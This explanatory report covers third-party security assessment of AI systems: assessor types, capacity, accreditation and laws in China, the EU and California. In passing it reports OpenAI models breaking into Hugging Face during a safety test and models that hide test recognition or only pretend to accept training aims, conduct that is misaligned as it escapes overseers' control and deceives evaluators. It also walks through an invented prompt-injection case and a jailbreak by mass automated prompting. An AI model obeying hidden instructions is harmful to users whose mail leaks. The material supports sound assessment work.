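# Third-party security assessment of AI systems: assessors, indicators, methods and platforms

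## What a third-party security assessment of an AI system is

A third-party security assessment of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the company that develops it, by a body that neither built nor bought the system. The assessor may test the system, read internal records or interview staff. It then reports its findings to the developer, a government or the public. Accountants and product-testing laboratories have done comparable work in other industries for decades. Assessment of AI systems is newer, and people in the field still use its basic terms in different ways.

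### Who assesses, and what they do

The terms first, second and third party come from product testing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, classifies assessment activities by who performs them. A provider that examines its own product performs a first-party assessment. A second party, such as a bank trying out an assistant before buying it, has an interest in the product as a user. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

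According to the ISO/IEC notes to these definitions, a consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control performs a first-party activity, so an AI developer does not get a third-party test simply by hiring an outside firm. The notes also list regulators that implement product legislation among the organisations with a user interest, which makes them second parties.

The term "third party" is used more loosely in AI. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts state evaluators as third parties. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, also lets a developer's own staff carry out one kind of assessment, provided they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original work. The definition given at the start includes government institutes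 but excludes a developer's own staff, however separate their team.

"Assessment" is the broadest word for the work itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, apply it to any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or company, rigorous or informal. Four narrower terms cause most of the confusion:

- An evaluation measures what a model or system does. The evaluator sets it 200 tasks, say, and counts how many it completes. An evaluation needs no pass mark.
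- An audit does need one. The auditor compares claims, systems and practices with stated criteria, and ISO/IEC expect those criteria to exist before the audit starts. Auditors draw on records and interviews as well as tests.
- Certification is a third party's formal statement that the object meets the requirements. ISO/IEC note that such a statement does not by itself give anyone a legal guarantee.
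- Red teaming is deliberate attack by testers. It is a method, and its results can feed an evaluation or an audit.

The AI Security Institute uses two styles of red teaming. Testers either follow the fixed steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start with a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model will help them pursue it. Because red teaming takes so much human effort, they usually try each scenario only once. A red-team report is therefore good evidence that a weakness exists but much poorer evidence that there are none.

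The institute also considered the science too new for evaluations to certify a system as safe. It wrote this before it changed its name in February 2025, and testing has developed since. Even so, outsiders who "tested" or "red-teamed" a model did not necessarily audit it, let alone certify it.

### What they assess

An assessor can examine a model, a system or a company. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, describes the model as the trained artefact, a neural network with its architecture and weights (the numbers set by training). A system is an application built on that model, with a user interface, data pipelines, safety filters and a setting in which people use it. One model can be part of many systems with different risks. For example, a model that only answers typed questions has no way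 to leak a user's email, but the same model could do so if it were connected to the user's mailbox, even with its weights unchanged.

Results from testing one of the two therefore do not automatically apply to the other. The AI Security Institute treats a new tool, such as web search, or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as a reason to test again after release.

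An assessment can also cover the company itself, because some risks do not show up in any product. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. Its staff decide who can copy the weights and whether a bad test result delays a launch. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole organisation after examining only one component. They want auditors to cover digital systems, computing hardware and governance together, and propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit justifies.

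### What "security" covers

Assessors also use the word "security" for at least three different things.

A third-party security assessment of an AI system can cover three areas. The first is resistance to attack, or how often outsiders succeed when they try to hijack the system or get past its safeguards. The second is the protection of model weights and data against theft and tampering. The third is the prevention of dangerous use or behaviour, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or acting covertly against its operator's wishes.

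Brundage and colleagues use "security" only for the first two meanings and place misuse and accidents under "safety". Despite its name, the AI Security Institute devotes much of its effort to the last meaning, testing for chemical, biological and cyber misuse and for autonomous action. The meanings also overlap. A user who tricks a model into explaining how to make a weapon has both attacked a safeguard and put the model to a dangerous use.

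Each meaning calls for different evidence. Hurel and colleagues give four examples of what outside evaluators test for: dangerous capabilities, a tendency towards covert or misaligned behaviour, safeguards that fail under pressure, and the help a model gives to people attempting harmful tasks. All four tests are useful, but none would show whether someone could steal the model's weights. To find that out, an assessor has to examine the company's networks, access rules and staff.

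The choice between "safety" and "security" is also partly political. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy's comment on the UK institute's change of name, distinguishes safety, the prevention of harm in general, from security, which often implies an adversary. The center worried that the new name might signal a dangerous narrowing of focus.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, shows how much its meaning can vary with context. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required providers to complete *anquan* evaluations to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' rights. When the Communist Party's leadership called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, the phrase appeared near passages on food, drugs and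 biosecurity, and Sheehan reads it as a reference to large-scale threats to the public. An English reader of a Chinese "AI security assessment" needs to find out which of these it tested.

### Why outsiders do it

The Frontier Model Forum gives three purposes for outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests, review whether they measure what they should, or check the reasoning that led from the test results to the decision to release. The Forum acknowledges that each approach has limits. Models give varying answers to the same input, so a rerun won't match the original results exactly. A review of test design won't catch an error in the code that ran the test. A review of documents shows how the developer intended its safeguards to work, which may not be how they work under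 stress.

Robustness means testing the same safety claim with other methods that the assessor chooses, including adversarial testing. Agreement between independent methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same method. But the result depends heavily on the testers' skill, and the most dangerous attacks may surface only after release.

Supplementation means providing expertise or capacity the developer lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist designs tests for the developer's internal use. It fits the third-party label least well. If the developer controls the specialist's work, ISO/IEC would class it as a first-party activity. Supplementation may well make the product safer, but it does not give the public an independent view.

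The Forum says outside assessment complements rather than replaces internal safety work. Its members are the companies under assessment, so they have an obvious interest in keeping the main role for themselves. But the argument is reasonable, because internal teams know their systems far better than outside assessors can. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more outside scrutiny, also describe auditing as a complement to internal practice.

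The main disagreement is about who sets the terms of an assessment. In the Forum's account, developers decide when and how deeply to engage assessors, based on what they judge most useful, and provide only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and have deep access to non-public information. Their main reason is that a developer pursuing capability, speed and market position is badly placed to decide when its product is too risky to release.

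Outside testing of frontier models grew out of voluntary arrangements. The UK institute began to build its team in November 2023 and was soon testing some models before release. Governments endorsed evaluations in the Bletchley declaration of 2023, and leading companies pledged safeguards at the Seoul summit in 2024. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK institute had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025, and that its US counterpart made voluntary testing agreements with developers and shifted its focus towards national security. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 committed to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, a step towards the legal duties now being developed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the developer, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI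 would do the same.

### One claim, from the developer's statement to the report

Suppose a developer sells an assistant that reads a user's mail and files, and claims that it "resists instructions hidden in documents." Attacks that use such instructions are called prompt injection. For example, someone sends the user a document containing an instruction to forward recent messages to a stranger. The assistant reads the instruction along with the rest of the text and may obey it. The case and its numbers are invented, but the steps are those of a real assessment.

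The claim is too vague to test. The assessor has to establish which version of the assistant it covers, with which tools switched on, for which kinds of document and against how determined an attacker. These details also make clear that the claim is about a system's resistance to attack, not about whether the weights are safe. ISO/IEC distinguish two ways of confirming a claim, verification and validation, and both apply here. The assessor can verify that the assistant resisted 300 attacks last month, because those attacks have already happened. The assessor can only validate the claim that it will resist attacks in customers' offices, which means establishing that the claim is plausible for that use.

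The assessor then chooses an indicator, which is an observable quantity with a rule for interpreting it. The obvious choice is the share of attacks that succeed, where an attack succeeds if the assistant carries out any part of the hidden instruction. An assistant that refuses to open documents would score perfectly on this measure, so the assessor also counts how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completes. The pass mark should be set before anyone sees the results, because almost any number looks acceptable to someone who wants to release the product. The AI Security Institute aims to do the same for its capability thresholds.

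The test is the procedure for measuring the indicator. Suppose the developer planted instructions in 300 documents and none succeeded. Even if those documents were a random sample of the attacks that customers will face, the true success rate could be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They are not a random sample, because attackers look for what works and then repeat it.

An assessor who aims to confirm a result reruns the 300 documents and checks the scoring. One who tests for robustness writes new attacks, which takes skill, because a weak attacker makes any assistant look secure. Accreditation, where it exists, gives readers some reason to trust the assessor's competence. Independence matters here too, because a good result is weaker evidence if the developer chose the attacks or could drop the assessor after a poor result.

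The assessor also needs a platform to run the tests on. A harness supplies the assistant with a mailbox, files and instructions, and a sandbox keeps any forwarded message from reaching a real person. The AI Security Institute wrote Inspect, an open-source framework for building such tests. The choice of platform can change what the assessor tests. If the harness connects directly to the model and bypasses the product's filters, the result describes the model rather than the assistant that the claim was about.

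Suppose the assessor now runs 400 new attacks, and 24 succeed, 21 of them through comments in spreadsheets. It can report a success rate of 6 per cent for this version, with these tools and this amount of attack effort. How much more it can say depends on its access. It can tell from outputs alone that messages went out. It might learn from internal logs that the filter never read spreadsheet comments, which would explain most of the failures and help the developer repair them. If it also had access to staff and records, it could ask whether anyone at the company already knew about the problem. Each step supports a higher assurance level and requires the developer to reveal more.

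The report explains the finding to people who did not see the test. Brundage and colleagues want it to state the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, recommendations, and the conditions under which the conclusions hold. Readers then know to stop relying on the conclusions when, for example, the developer adds web search. The company's board may receive the full text and the public a redacted version. Leaving out the 24 successful documents makes sense because they would work against customers until the developer fixes the fault. But without them, an outside reader cannot tell whether the attacks were sophisticated or simple, and has to trust the assessor.

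## Who carries out assessments and what they need to do the work

An assessor is easier to trust if it had the means to do the job properly. Those means are expert staff, computing power, private test material, secure premises, access to the system, and steady funding. The bodies that now do this work vary widely in how much of each they have.

### The parts of capacity

Of the things assessors need, expert staff are probably the hardest to find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for people who can assess frontier models and who understand how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to accept the aims its developer is training into it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team has to match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role that none of its members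 knows (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). By that standard, even a team of excellent machine-learning researchers would have gaps, perhaps in data-centre security or legal compliance.

Testing also uses a lot of computing power, since the evaluator must run the model many times, often on tasks that take hours. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that accurate security benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are becoming prohibitively expensive to build as the tests grow.

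The test material has to be private because a developer may train its model on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the score then partly measures memory. New material can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the information for a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

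An assessor that holds details of unpublished flaws, or detailed questions about pathogens, needs secure premises to prevent their theft. It also has to contain the model it is testing. In July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sometimes the developer provides the premises. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, office space, company hardware and access to internal systems.

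Few testers get access on that scale. According to Axios, researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Some used to get weeks with a model before its release and now get days.

Steady funding lets assessors hire and train people before they have a specific job. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) call current funding brittle because many assessors are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they examine.

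Having more of one resource rarely makes up for a shortage of another. Chiodo says that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because auditors mainly need access to people. Extra money is similarly of little use to a tester who has reached the usage limit five days before a release.

### State institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the largest and best-funded government bodies in the field. It is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with a mandate to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, and it has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a figure of £360 million,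 but this is the government's total backing, equal to more than five years of funding at the current rate. The newspaper puts the budget of the institute's US counterpart at about $10 million this year. At the newspaper's exchange rate, the UK institute's annual funding is nearly nine times that amount.

The UK institute has no regulatory power, so it depends on companies to let it test their models before release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The extent of its access beyond the models themselves is less clear. The institute says its collaborations give it privileged access to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how companies train and create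 the top models.

The institute publishes research and testing tools and awards grants to outside researchers, but it shares many findings only with certain government agencies and companies. Developers can use these private findings to fix faults, though they are of little use to customers choosing between products.

State institutes can test against classified threats, which other assessors mostly can't. If an intelligence agency learns which step in making a weapon is holding a hostile group back, only an evaluator with security clearance would know to check whether a model supplies that step. According to *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, some people in private industry can get clearance, but large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector and, for the most sensitive material, impossible. The UK institute is well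 placed for this work because it cooperates with the country's national security agencies, and its interim director used to be a senior AI official at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

This advantage applies to only part of the field, however. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that much of the work on biological risk needs no clearance. An evaluator can learn a good deal by testing how well a model guides someone through ordinary laboratory methods and helps them when an experiment fails.

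The mandate of the US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), leans more towards standards. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the Commerce Secretary directed it in June 2025 to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. Earlier that year, as the US AI Safety Institute, it had authorised a private company, Scale AI, to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* relays the company's argument that governments would have to spend time and money building their own testing infrastructure and would still be unlikely to meet demand. Scale AI stood to gain from this argument, but CAISI, with a budget of about $10 million, could hardly test every important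 model by itself.

Both institutes belong to an international network of ten members. The others come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

The network's members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. In 2026 they completed a first guidance document for third-party evaluators, as described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute added that evaluators short of time, computing power, access or expertise should first establish which decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision. They should then start with light tests and go deeper only where those show a signal.

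Some members of the network are still building the ability to test frontier models themselves. Japan AISI's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute's guides, open-source testing tools and work on standards, and lists the ability to run its own evaluations as a future aim. Japan's cabinet decided in December 2025 to roughly double the institute's staff immediately. The institute reports that recruitment is hard because AI specialists are scarce and civil-service rules limit their pay. Britain's institute has a milder version of this problem. Its staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

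### Non-profits

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California, chose its own mandate. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it planned to assess regularly whether the frontier AI industry is at significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. It would assess each company as a whole and combine the results into public reports on the industry. METR published a Frontier Risk Report in May 2026 and an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that August.

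Donations pay for this work. METR accepts no compensation for risk assessment, although developers give it access and free tokens, the units of model use they normally sell. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, about five times its total contributions for 2024. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so the figure is not an annual budget.

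Other groups have narrower specialities. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, tested whether models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, and found that the effects were small on average. SecureBio works on biological risk. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes SecureBio's work for Anthropic as narrow reviews. Apollo Research evaluates models for developers. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, well before its release. If he is right, more outside assessors are needed, and they need to be present for much longer than a pre-release test lasts.

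A non-profit funded by donations has less to lose than a commercial assessor when it publishes an unwelcome conclusion, because it has no fee at stake. In November 2026 METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

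Non-profits can also study questions that no client would pay them to study. Thurnherr and colleagues see flexibility for experimental work as an advantage of funding third parties, and less oversight of quality as a disadvantage. These groups cannot require companies to give them access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

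### Commercial firms

Commercial assessors work for clients, and the contract sets their mandate. Vals AI, founded in 2024, builds tests of how well models perform tasks in industries such as law, finance and software development. It keeps the tasks secret so that developers can't train on them. Inc. Russia reports that developers pay for the tests, an arrangement Vals AI's co-founder compares to a student paying to sit a university entrance exam. Customers also use the results to choose between models. Vals AI runs a separate programme for US federal agencies.

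Unlike a ministry or a charity, a company of this kind can raise capital against future income. Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, and its revenue has grown eightfold since 2025. Such funding can pay for test material long before any client uses it.

Larger firms can use their existing staff. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is to place employees inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Irregular, a smaller security firm, specialises in testing what models can do in cyberattacks. Both firms get access through their contracts, and the client usually receives the main output.

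Certification companies have long experience inspecting the same kind of object against fixed requirements. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to a boiler explosion that killed a worker at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Its successors now certify vehicles and medical devices. This experience is most useful where requirements are settled, but Krywko reports that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer involves. For now, certifiers are better equipped to check a company's management procedures than to judge whether its newest model is dangerous.

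### Chinese state-linked bodies

In China, state-linked bodies combine testing with other official work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tests models and publishes results. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) evaluates technology products and runs a qualification scheme.

The Beijing government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) announces the opening of a centre in the city's Mentougou district on 1 March 2026. The centre plans to test data and AI security, assess risks and develop standards, using the computing power of a local AI industry cluster. The district wants it to support a pilot zone for the security industry. The announcement gives no budget, headcount or completed tests, so it is weak evidence of how much the centre can do.

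A body that helps write standards and also tests against them can explain to a developer what Chinese requirements mean in practice, which a foreign assessor would struggle to do. It may still lack expertise in other risks. For example, a centre that spent most of its *anquan* testing on politically sensitive content would do little work on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### How many people the work would need

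Published headcounts give a rough idea of how many people could do this work.

| Body | Staff | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | about 200 | Japan AISI |
| US CAISI | about 60 | Japan AISI |
| EU AI Office | about 60 | Japan AISI |
| Japan AISI | about 30, including part-time staff | Japan AISI |
| METR | fewer than 50 full-time | CNBC |
| Vals AI | 25 to 30 | Inc. Russia and CNBC |

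The size of the UK institute's staff is uncertain. The New York Times reports roughly 100 employees, while the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper's figure may count only the technical staff.

Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Their pledges included working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. If each company admitted one team the size of METR's six-person team at Anthropic, the six companies would need 36 evaluators. If each admitted teams of that size from two organisations, so that one could catch what the other missed, they would need 72.

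Thirty-six people would be more than 70 per cent of METR's full-time staff, and METR has other work to do. Seventy-two would be more than CAISI's entire staff and nearly as many as METR and Vals AI employ combined. The four government bodies in the table have about 350 staff in total, but many of those people write policy, guides or standards, and they could not all move into company offices.

Six people per company may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports, and would still leave some of the material unread. He points out that large banks, which Anthropic used as a comparison, get whole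 teams of resident examiners. If a team needed 12 people, the totals would double to 72 and 144.

A periodic study takes far less labour than a permanent team. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort on its November assessment at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks, with about fifteen interviews. Studying all six companies this way would take about 165 person-weeks, which is less than a year's work for four people. But the study dealt only with the speed of AI research and development, and would not have covered the theft of model weights or the strength of safeguards against misuse. The size of the shortage therefore depends heavily on what the companies meant by working with an evaluator, which the accord does not make clear.

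### Whether assessors can catch up

More staff would not solve everything, because assessment methods are also underdeveloped. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Results can vary for more reasons when assessors test a system instead of a single model, and for still more when several agents work together. Axios reports that many frontier models now score highly on routine cyber tests, which makes their abilities difficult to measure properly. Cisco wrote its own benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them.

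Models also make the work harder by recognising tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they recognised the person they were talking to, but that newer models no longer reveal this. He said the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. A larger team using the same methods would have the same problem.

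An optimist would reply that money is now arriving and that AI can do part of the work. METR and Vals AI have raised large sums by the standards of this field, and Andrew Freedman, head of the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that he expects an influx of capital. Vals AI had only eight employees when its recent growth began, so a firm with money can evidently hire quickly. Automation also helps. When a chatbot refused to give the UK institute's testers instructions for making anthrax, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it complied. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used its free tokens at Anthropic mostly for data analysis.

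This reply is most convincing about the volume of material, since software can search incident reports and test logs much faster than six people can read them. That answers part of Krell's objection. The reply is less convincing about the interviews that Chiodo considers essential, and about judging whether a test measures the right thing. An assessor that uses the developer's model for analysis is relying on the product it is examining, so it needs to check samples by hand or repeat the work with another company's model.

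Assessors with enough money can buy computing power and unpublished software flaws within weeks, but people who can assess a frontier developer take longer to train, and AI companies want to hire many of the same people. More money also won't give assessors extra days with a model before release unless the developer agrees to wait. The new funding will probably ease the shortage of equipment and test material first, while experienced staff and sound methods remain scarce for some time.

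## Accreditation, registration and legal duties

Good assessors are scarce, and buyers may struggle to recognise them. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and its efforts as largely ad hoc. Shea Brown, founder of the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients can't tell from outside whether a company is equipped to do the work, and that they rely instead on reputation and personal contacts.

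Accreditation is meant to test an assessor's competence. Registration is a weaker measure that mainly records who the assessor is. Neither gives a developer any reason to hire an assessor, so some governments have also considered requiring assessment by law.

### How accreditation works

An assessor applies to an accreditation body to be accredited for a specific kind of work. The body checks the applicant's procedures and records and watches its staff carry out real jobs. If the applicant passes, the body keeps visiting and can later withdraw the accreditation. Accreditation covers only the work in the application, so a laboratory accredited to test drinking water is not accredited to test a chatbot's security.

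The requirements depend on what the assessor does, and three international standards matter most for AI.

ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories. A laboratory must show that its staff are competent, that its methods suit their purpose and that it has evaluated the uncertainty of its results. It must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where a suitable comparison exists. For AI, several laboratories might attack the same version of a model and investigate any difference in their success rates, such as 2 per cent at one and 9 per cent at another.

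ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products. It assumes a set of requirements that the product either meets or doesn't. Someone who took no part in the evaluation must make the final decision, and the certifier may not design the product or advise the client on it.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, and adds to the general rules for auditors of management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures through which a company runs its AI work, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what it should contain. Under ISO/IEC 42006, audit teams must know about AI and its risks, and the certifying body must allow enough time for the audit.

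All three standards work best when people already agree on what good work looks like. Brown told Fathom that there are no hard standards yet for what counts as sufficient testing or a sufficient safety metric. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said she helps the client define "good" in every engagement. An accreditation body could check that her company follows its own method carefully, but it would have much more trouble judging whether the method catches the failures that matter.

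### A certified company with a vulnerable model

The invented mail assistant from the first section obeyed hidden instructions in 24 of 400 new attacks. Its developer could still hold a current ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier. The certifier may have done its job properly, though a customer who saw both facts might think it had been careless.

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that the developer had a working management system, within a stated scope, when the auditors visited. This means that someone was responsible for AI risks and that the developer had a procedure for assessing them, applied it, monitored the results and corrected faults. The auditors checked this by looking at a sample of records. They did not have to attack the assistant, and the standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

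The developer's staff might have followed the procedure exactly even if they knew about the problem, for example by measuring the 6 per cent success rate, recording it and getting a manager's approval to accept the risk. The auditors could have objected if the procedure required a test for prompt injection and nobody had run one, or if staff had found the spreadsheet fault and ignored it. The certificate therefore gives some reason to expect the developer to find and handle faults in an orderly way, but it is poor evidence of how many faults the assistant has today.

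To learn about the assistant itself, the customer needs a test report, preferably from a laboratory accredited for that type of test. Even that report could mislead, because if the accredited method reused the developer's 300 original documents, a competent laboratory would again find no successful attacks. A product certificate would add a pass mark, but it would be only about as informative as the test it was based on.

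Some assurance bodies now combine the two kinds of evidence. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering from the accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with a certification that includes technical tests of AI agents and quarterly retesting. The retests matter because an AI product can change several times between annual audits. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in this market's growth.

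### China's qualification for security service providers

China has an entry scheme specifically for AI security work. The state-linked China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) sets out the lowest of the scheme's five levels in a June 2026 guide for applicants.

An applicant must be an independent entity, in principle with its own legal personality. It needs at least four full-time registered information security professionals, fixed premises, and suitable equipment for development and testing. Everyone involved in the service must sign a confidentiality agreement. The applicant also needs experience in AI security, and none of its projects in that field may have failed a client's acceptance check in the past two years.

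CNITSEC then examines 12 kinds of technical ability, in four groups:

- For foundation models, the applicant must be able to control security over the model's whole life, assess the training environment, and detect and respond to risks in the model.
- For data, it must be able to control security at every stage, classify data and manage permissions, and check compliance.
- For the environment in which the system runs, it must be able to isolate and protect it, monitor it and repair flaws, and restore it after an incident.
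- For applications, it must be able to manage security throughout, control generated content, and detect and block risks.

Six further abilities concern the running of projects, such as quality assurance and coordination with suppliers.

The examination has two stages. A project team reviews documents, interviews staff and watches them operate their tools and test environments. A panel of experts then checks whether the evidence is sufficient and the team's conclusion reasonable. The process should take no more than six months, not counting the time the applicant takes to supply missing material and handle contracts and payment. The fee is 36,000 yuan, with 21,000 for the examination and 15,000 for three years of dues. Renewal costs the same. CNITSEC can respond to violations by issuing a warning, setting a deadline for correction, or suspending or cancelling the certificate.

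The five levels, from Level 1 ("basic execution") to Level 5 ("continuous improvement"), measure the maturity of a firm's processes. A firm can therefore reach a higher level by planning and measuring its work better, without necessarily getting better at finding weaknesses in models. CNITSEC would learn more about that skill if it gave every applicant the same model with hidden weaknesses and counted how many each one found, but the guide describes no such exercise.

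The scheme covers firms that build and maintain protections as well as firms that test them, and the Level 1 requirements in the guide do not prohibit a firm from testing its own work. CNITSEC also offers consultancy and development services alongside its evaluations. A Level 1 certificate indicates to a Chinese buyer that a firm has the basic staff, equipment and record for AI security work, but the buyer would still have to ask whether the firm is independent of the system it will assess.

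### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes different duties on high-risk systems and on the most powerful general-purpose models.

High-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, must meet cybersecurity and other requirements. Most of their providers may check compliance themselves, which is a first-party assessment in ISO/IEC terms. But the provider of a biometric system that has not fully applied the relevant European standards must use a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. AI in products such as medical devices generally goes through the existing checks for those products.

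A notified body's certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years, and a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. Providers that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

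Separate rules require providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as the risk of large-scale cyberattacks, to evaluate the models and reduce the risks. The Code of Practice gives providers a way to demonstrate compliance and, as Koivula and Tlaie point out, specifies situations in which they need an independent assessment. Signatories must bring in qualified external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or unless they searched early and could not find anyone suitable.

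The second exception makes the definition of a qualified evaluator unusually important. If the standard is too low, a developer can choose a weak assessor. But the field has few experienced people, so if the standard is too high, a developer can truthfully say that nobody qualified was available.

The European Commission's AI Office is still working out its standard for external evaluators. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the response was positive, with some questions and concerns. Under the proposal, evaluators should have expertise in the risk they assess and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The office describes these as its current views,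 which may change.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the July workshop did not cover the requirements for those experts. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a RAND working paper, lists the possible consequences of a bad result: the office could request more information or new safeguards, have the model removed from the market or, in extreme cases, impose a fine. An external evaluator hired by the developer has none of these powers.

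### California

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the laws are meant to stop AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology. The headline overstates the laws' effect. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the enacted text, states explicitly that the law does not require anyone to undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in the state.

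SB 813 creates an official status for assessors. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". It must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the company it assesses. An organisation may accept payment from that company at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. A designated organisation reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding. The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must take account of misrepresentations, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, among other failures.

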